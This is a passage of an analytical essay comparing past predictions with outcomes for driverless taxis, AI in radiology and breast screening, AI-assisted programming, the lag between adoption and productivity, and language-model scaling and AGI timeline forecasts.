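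On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to nearly every collision, and Waymo's cars do it too, but it is dangerous in the rare case when a person is under the car.

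California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging, and Cruise halted its service nationwide. It released a software fix for its 950 cars in November, but never restarted its driverless taxi business. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The fault took only about a month to fix, so the loss of regulators' trust and the cost of continuing ended the project.

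### Tesla without a supervisor

Tesla chose to use cameras without lidar or detailed maps, and to have a neural network learn most of the driving. If this works, Tesla can enter a new city without much preparation. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, sees some evidence for the strategy in a 90-city tour by Wayve, a British company with a similar approach. But Wayve's tour was a demonstration with a person at the wheel.

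Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In January 2026 it began offering the public rides without a monitor, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026). Musk had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025. In June 2026 only about 20 were running unsupervised, all in Austin, while Waymo had 577 cars registered in Texas. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Tesla's Austin cars had 17 known crashes with monitors on board.

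Tesla's unsupervised mileage has grown quickly since then. In July the company's head of AI reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By 3 September the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Between those reports Tesla drove about 100,000 miles a week, a fortieth of Waymo's rate.

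The July record is weak evidence of safety, partly because Tesla didn't define "notable" and partly because the distance was short. Human drivers on the Austin streets where Waymo operates have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which would average 1.2 in 380,000 miles. A car with the same crash rate would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A clean record over the full million miles would be stronger evidence, because the same car would have only a 4% chance of achieving it.

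### 271 million miles

The evidence for Waymo is much better. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates imply the following crash counts.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
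| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which matters because dense areas have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit while in traffic, whoever was at fault.

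Because people don't report every crash to the police, the researchers also assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes were unreported and raised the benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The researchers did not correct the benchmark for serious injuries, where Waymo's advantage is largest. Three crashes is a small number, but if chance is the only source of error, the true reduction is still likely to be at least 85%.

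The result has also been stable. When Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human rate of 2.80. Waymo's own staff did this work, but they published it in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

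The comparison has several limits:

- It covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles.
- The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. An alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- Waymo adjusts for location but not for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night.
- Some cars have no passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt. This can't explain the similar drop in airbag deployments.
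- If Waymo hasn't yet obtained the police report on a crash, it records the severity as unknown, so the three serious crashes could become four or five.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to compare them. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Waymo must have passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles in July 2026, but that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Waymo wasn't to blame, but RAND's calculation includes deaths regardless of fault, so the threshold rises to 435 million miles.

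### November 2026

In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to change their software, and later resumed them. Its cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

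On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That is hard to accept, given that there were eleven in 40 days, all of a kind that had already led to a recall.

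On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering the whole fleet. One was for cars that misunderstood police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other was for the closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to stay off freeways.

Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and none of the cars hit anything, so the incidents wouldn't appear in a count of crashes. The safety comparison also leaves out freeways. A fleet can have a very good average record and still be bad at something most people do easily.

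Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal regulators are asking whether the update worked, because most of the known violations came after it. Waymo has now had to return to two faults it had already tried to fix, so the simple models of the long tail may underestimate the work needed for each additional nine of reliability.

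### Failures that need a large fleet

Such basic mistakes surfaced so late partly because the early test cars drove too few miles to reveal rare faults. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in six years. At that rate, they would have needed about 46 years to encounter a fault that occurs once in ten million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, encounters the same fault every two or three weeks.

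The cars also all run much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next one probably will too. This may be how three cars came to enter the same closure near Burlingame. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but they don't all make the same mistake at once.

Some failures happen only when there are many cars. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stalled cars blocked intersections. Seventy agents can handle requests that are spread out, but not requests from hundreds of cars in the same hour. A test fleet of 55 cars could not have revealed this problem, however far it drove. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports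 that traffic jams on 4 July added to the city's complaints.

### A taxi in some cities, or a car that drives anywhere

The record looks very different depending on which goal the promise described.

| | Taxi service in some cities | Cars that drive anywhere and replace most drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already working in 2015 | Test cars in traffic, with safety drivers | The same |
| Reached? | Yes, in Phoenix in 2020 and in ten cities by about mid-2026 | No |
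| Delay factor | About 1 for Google's hope of a 2020 launch; about 1.4 for the ten-city bet | At least 5.5 for Musk's 2015 promise |
| New idea needed? | Probably not for Phoenix; unclear for 15 cities | Unknown |

The people who said that only engineering remained were roughly right about the narrow goal, and some of them were right about the timing. But most of the public promises were broader. The goal shrank from driving on any road in any conditions to driving in mapped areas with mild weather, and since November it has shrunk again to exclude freeways. Waymo was fairly open about its limits, so this was more a sensible way to build driverless cars than a trick. Still, the Phoenix launch should not count as the arrival of the car that Musk described.

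The broad goal is still a long way off. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and Waymo's cars drive about 200 million, or roughly one mile in every 15,000. If Waymo's mileage doubled every fifteen months, close to the recent growth rate of its rides, it would take about 13 years to reach a tenth of American driving.

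## 2016–2026: radiology, software work and the task of integration

A driverless taxi saves no labour until it works without a driver. Software that reads medical scans or writes code can be useful much sooner, because a professional can check its output. AI tools for both jobs therefore reached customers within a few years, but fitting them into the rest of radiologists' and programmers' work took longer.

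### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. Deep learning had just become very good at recognising images, and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, seemed to do little else.

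Accurate tools came quickly. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that by the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology. Nearly all took a streamlined route that only requires the maker to show that a device performs as well as one already on sale. Just 0.3% of the radiology tools had a registered prospective trial (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

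Use of AI in radiology grew more slowly than the number of products. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI at work. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Meanwhile, the number of radiologists in the United States rose about 10% in ten years, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025. Mousa puts the pay increase since 2015 at about 48%, though consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same years. Radiologists' caseloads also grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

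If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, fewer new radiologists would have qualified from about 2021 onwards, because training takes five or six years. At roughly 1,200 training places a year, a halt from 2016 to 2020 would have meant up to 6,000 fewer radiologists. That would have almost doubled the current shortage, if the number of advertised posts is a fair measure of it.

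In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Gans likewise separates Hinton's forecast about reading images from his advice about training doctors. The distinction is fair, but the advice made sense only if the job was going to shrink, so narrowing the forecast afterwards doesn't vindicate his original claim. For the job as a whole, the delay factor is at least 2 for the five-year forecast and at least 1 for the ten-year forecast, whose deadline has just arrived.

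### Why the job survived

Most of the tools answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Using more tools doesn't replace a radiologist, partly because false alarms accumulate and somebody has to check them. If a hospital ran 20 tools on every chest scan and each wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients, 64% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the errors are independent.

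Mousa reports that accuracy also falls by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and developers tend to train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are the cases doctors find easiest. One model labelled surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. Yet 38% of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024 were tested on data from a single hospital. Each new hospital therefore has to test the tool again, and perhaps retrain it.

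Even a tool that works may not help the doctor who uses it. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In one experiment, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many seemed to assume that a film with no marks showed no cancer. Wide adoption was a poor sign of success because clinics were being paid to use the software. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

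Removing the doctor would avoid that problem but create others. The FDA demands much more evidence for a tool that works alone, including proof that it will refuse images it can't handle. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has checked, because a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, pay for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let software work alone would therefore take on more risk and lose income.

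One device shows that a company can overcome some of these obstacles. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and no physician has to read the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The maker agrees to cover damages from the software's mistakes, but only for a very narrow task, screening adults with good photographs and no earlier diagnosis.

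Finally, reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists. With 25% more scans, and other duties growing in step, they would need about 20% fewer than before (0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8). The other tasks therefore explain why the profession wouldn't disappear, but not why it grew. A reader of Mousa's article also objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read images.

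Demand may matter more. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General roughly doubled their productivity in reading CT scans within a year. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and in the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Some of these obstacles are technical, and better models could remove them. Others resemble the ones that kept MYCIN out of hospitals. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because American hospitals faced all of them at once. The head of New York City's public hospitals says he could replace many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. If he is right, rules are now a bigger obstacle than the accuracy of the models.

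### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden has given AI a large role in breast screening, alongside radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

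About 90% of the scans needed only one reader. For every 100 women, that means 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%, close to the 44% the researchers measured.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
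| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancers in the second row, called interval cancers, are the best check on whether the readers missed anything. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them. That difference could easily be chance, because the trial's margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether the AI method was no worse than double reading, and it passed.

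The extra detections are much less likely to be due to chance, but their value is uncertain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would have been found later or never caused harm, and the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

Breast screening in neighbouring countries also detected more cancers with AI. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, and the reading workload fell by a third. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so MASAI is the stronger evidence.

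Integration was easy in Sweden because the AI replaced a second opinion. A radiologist still read every scan and remained responsible for it, so nobody had to rewrite the rules on liability or payment. The images were also standard, and the question was always the same. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the remaining step "a rather low bar", since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing computers. Many Swedish regions have already begun doing this. But Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, cautions in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) that the trial does not support replacing the staff. The AI saved nearly half of the reading while radiologists stayed in place, which is a useful goal but a smaller one than Hinton's.

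### A company that doubled its output of code

Programming has fewer of these outside obstacles. Programmers need no licence, no insurer has to approve their tools, and everything they produce is already digital. If regulation were the main cause of delay, AI should have raised software output quickly.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before merging). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The firm reached its target in the tenth month, which gives a delay factor of about 0.8.

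Individual developers' decisions to use AI tools explain only part of the increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, output rose about 12% when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times the old level with continued use. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It may reflect better models, automated checking or something unrelated to AI, so AI's true effect was to multiply output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1.

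Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Human reviewers could not keep up, because the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of changes.

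The firm didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes than before. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure would miss faults that surface slowly or make the code harder to maintain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Conditions at the firm were close to ideal, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so other firms would probably gain less.

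### From lines of code to software people use

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (small saved changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users).

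The likely reason is that each stage needs something besides the output of the stage before. More code doesn't help much if the same person still has to decide which features belong together, test them and answer for the result. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which human effort at each stage stays fixed. With the values that best fit their data, a stage that receives *x* times as much input produces

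*y* = (0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much output. As *x* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and *y* approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited free code would therefore raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. Feeding each result into the next stage gives the predictions below for autocomplete, an early kind of tool that suggests code as the developer types.

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
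| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits these numbers well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two free values to match them. It also treats every stage alike, although the stages of real software work differ.

Demand limits how much new software gets used after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But together, each month's new apps collected no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that firms write for their own use,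 where much of the benefit could be.

### Offices and electric motors

In the wider economy, too, AI use is broad but its measured effects are much smaller. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. For the third quarter of 2026, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These surveys measure different things, and a flat share of companies could hide growing gains at some of them. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that access to a capable model is enough to produce large effects.

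Preparatory work is one reason. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, found that companies often deployed agents by building on years of earlier work on their data and software. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records before launching an agent to help fans. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trials had never reached wide use.

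A similar delay followed the introduction of electric power. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used that history to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Public power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, roughly forty years after the technology was ready.

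In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This often meant building a new factory, and owners were slow to abandon old ones that still made money.

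The company that He and colleagues studied had a milder version of the same problem, with large gains in new projects and small ones in old code. But the history of electric motors is a better guide to why gains lag behind adoption than to how long the lag will last. Building power stations and factories took up much of the forty years, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

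### Could AI do its own integration?

People who expect a much shorter lag can point first to how fast AI has spread. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in November 2022, faster than any earlier consumer application. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products by September 2026. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% after a similar time.

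That comparison partly reflects the phones and internet connections that ChatGPT's users already had. The same survey estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Typing a question into a website requires no change to anyone's job, so the speed of ChatGPT's spread is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital can reorganise its radiology department.

A stronger argument is that integration is skilled work, much of it done at a computer. A capable enough agent could clean up the customer records, connect the old systems, write the tests and review the code, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them.

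There is some evidence that this has begun. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents raised the output of later stages by more than the formula predicts from extra code alone. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which suggests they take over some of the packaging as well as the writing. At the firm He and colleagues studied, AI did much of the reviewing that its own output had made necessary. Outside programming, Lorica reports that the company Lovelace has cut some data preparation from months to days, and that a shipyard executive with no technical background built about 20 agents. Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and none measures an agent carrying out a whole integration project. Agents' error rates also limit how much of this work a firm can leave unchecked.

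The two software studies differ on what drives the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the benefit of one leading tool rose sharply when a better model came out, and they think models matter more than practice. The study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used the tools more, with no clear extra benefit to AI users after any new model. Their test was weak because almost everyone at the firm was using AI by then. If Demirer and colleagues are right, the next models will ease the bottleneck without much help from managers, but if practice matters more, firms will have to wait for their staff to learn.

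Even a very capable agent can do only the parts of integration that its owner controls. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A software firm can let an agent rewrite its code and approve the changes the same afternoon. In a hospital, an agent might adapt a scan-reading model to the local equipment just as quickly, but under the American rules that Mousa describes, the retrained model would need new approval.

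## 2020–2026: language models and forecasts that were too slow

Bhabha, Musk and Hinton all gave dates that were too early, but forecasts of how language models would score on tests after 2020 were mostly too low. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The claim that only engineering separates such models from general AI is based on making the models bigger and training them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

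### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's errors shrink as its developers spend more computing power on training. Their measure, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If developers choose the model's size well, the loss follows a power law,

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05,

where *C* is the amount of computation and *C*₀ is a constant that the researchers estimated from their data.

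Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05)). A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right next word a probability of about 13.5% (e^−2). After the tenfold increase, the loss is 1.78 and the probability is about 17%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation, but progress was very regular, and some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range.

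In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The team kept the same kind of model but trained one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) on more text. It outperformed a model four times as large that had used about the same amount of computation.

The regularity made the remaining work look like engineering. A company could train small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The leaders of the National Ignition Facility had no such check on their computer models. But the curve predicted only the loss, and nobody could use it to tell when a model would be able to prove a theorem or run an office.

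### Training on answers that a computer can check

The second method is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write out many attempts, each with its reasoning. A program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failures less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. In a version published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the program subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The four correct attempts get a weight of about +1.7 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be near the limit of what the model can already do.

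OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that the method had raised the score of one of its models on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without using any worked solutions from people.

The method needs a quick and reliable way to grade answers. A program can compare a number with the answer key, run code against tests, or check every line of a formal proof, but no program can determine within seconds which of 16 wedding plans would have gone well.

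### The claims

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". The same month he said that someone would probably develop it during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

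A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei gave more specific dates. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, do Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. That spring, Brockman put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026).

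Altman's statement claims that only engineering remains, while most of the others give dates without saying whether new ideas are needed. Few of those dates have passed. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Amodei's forecast about developers can be judged in January 2027. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but firms still employ developers, so his forecast will almost certainly be wrong unless he meant only the writing of code. Hinton defended his forecast about radiologists by narrowing it in a similar way.

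### The case that ideas are missing

Ilya Sutskever helped start the deep learning boom in 2012 and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an "age of research". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. This is consistent with Kaplan's law, which implies that such an increase would cut the loss by about 21%, though a cut of that size could matter a lot for some tasks. Sutskever's main evidence was that models did very well on tests but much worse at practical work, which he thought was because they generalise poorly.

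He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He didn't say what, because his own company is working on it. Nobody can test a claim about an unnamed gap, and a company that sells research has a reason to say that the field needs research.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further. He told an audience in Davos that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" and would never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks an AI needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the AI's own actions will cause. He left Meta in November 2025 to build such models from video. They are meant to predict objects and events at an abstract level instead of predicting every pixel.

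LeCun cited the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive anywhere as evidence, and both were still missing in December 2026. He also said he couldn't imagine agents that work without predicting the consequences of their actions. But agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Either they don't need such predictions for this work, or they have learned to make them from text and code.

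Marcus argues that scaling laws are observations, like the long trend of improving computer chips, and can stop holding at any time. Buntz reports that Marcus had predicted GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and that some users reacted badly when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Marcus's deeper objection, which he dates to 1998, is that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training examples, so he favours systems that combine specialised parts. He is right that no law of nature guarantees the trend. But a slowdown in one method matters less if developers have a second one, and when GPT-5 came out they had already had the method behind o1 for almost a year.

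Many researchers shared these doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey for the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics, were surveyed for a study that ended in spring 2025. The survey question is a poor test of Altman's claim, because a researcher who expected a lot from reinforcement learning might not have counted it as scaling. More than 60% also thought human-like reasoning would need a system at least half based on symbols and rules. The models that won gold at a mathematics contest in summer 2025 reasoned in ordinary language, which is evidence against that view for at least one kind of reasoning.

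### Hassabis moves his date

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has taken a position between the two camps. In January 2026 he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. He then shortened his estimate of the time to AGI three times in nine months. The Chinese news site The Paper traces the later changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026).

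| When he spoke | Estimate | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Five to ten years, possibly the lower end | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The middle of Hassabis's range moved from 2033 to 2029, whereas Bhabha's and Musk's dates had moved later. He kept his definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, so he didn't get the earlier date by lowering the standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has proposed a hard test in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity.

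The new date is still a forecast. The Paper cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis also runs, as one reason for it. Isomorphic had not yet begun its first human trial, and even a successful drug would provide little evidence about the other abilities on his list.

Forecasts from outside the laboratories put AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the expected year was 2050, about twenty years later than Hassabis's date for a similarly demanding goal. Superforecasters,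 people with very accurate records on earlier questions, had a median of 2047.

### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests, one to four years ahead. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

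Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH as early as June 2025. A Google model reached that score three years sooner, a delay factor of about 0.2. The first-year miss looked worse by chance, because Google published the result on the day the question closed. But a separate team of forecasters, whom Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a careful estimate, had given only about a 25% chance of a higher score by 2026.

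Progress was slower than forecast on one of the four tests. It measured whether a model could still recognise pictures that someone had altered slightly to fool it. This test comes closer than the other three to measuring reliability, because it is designed to find the conditions under which a capable system fails.

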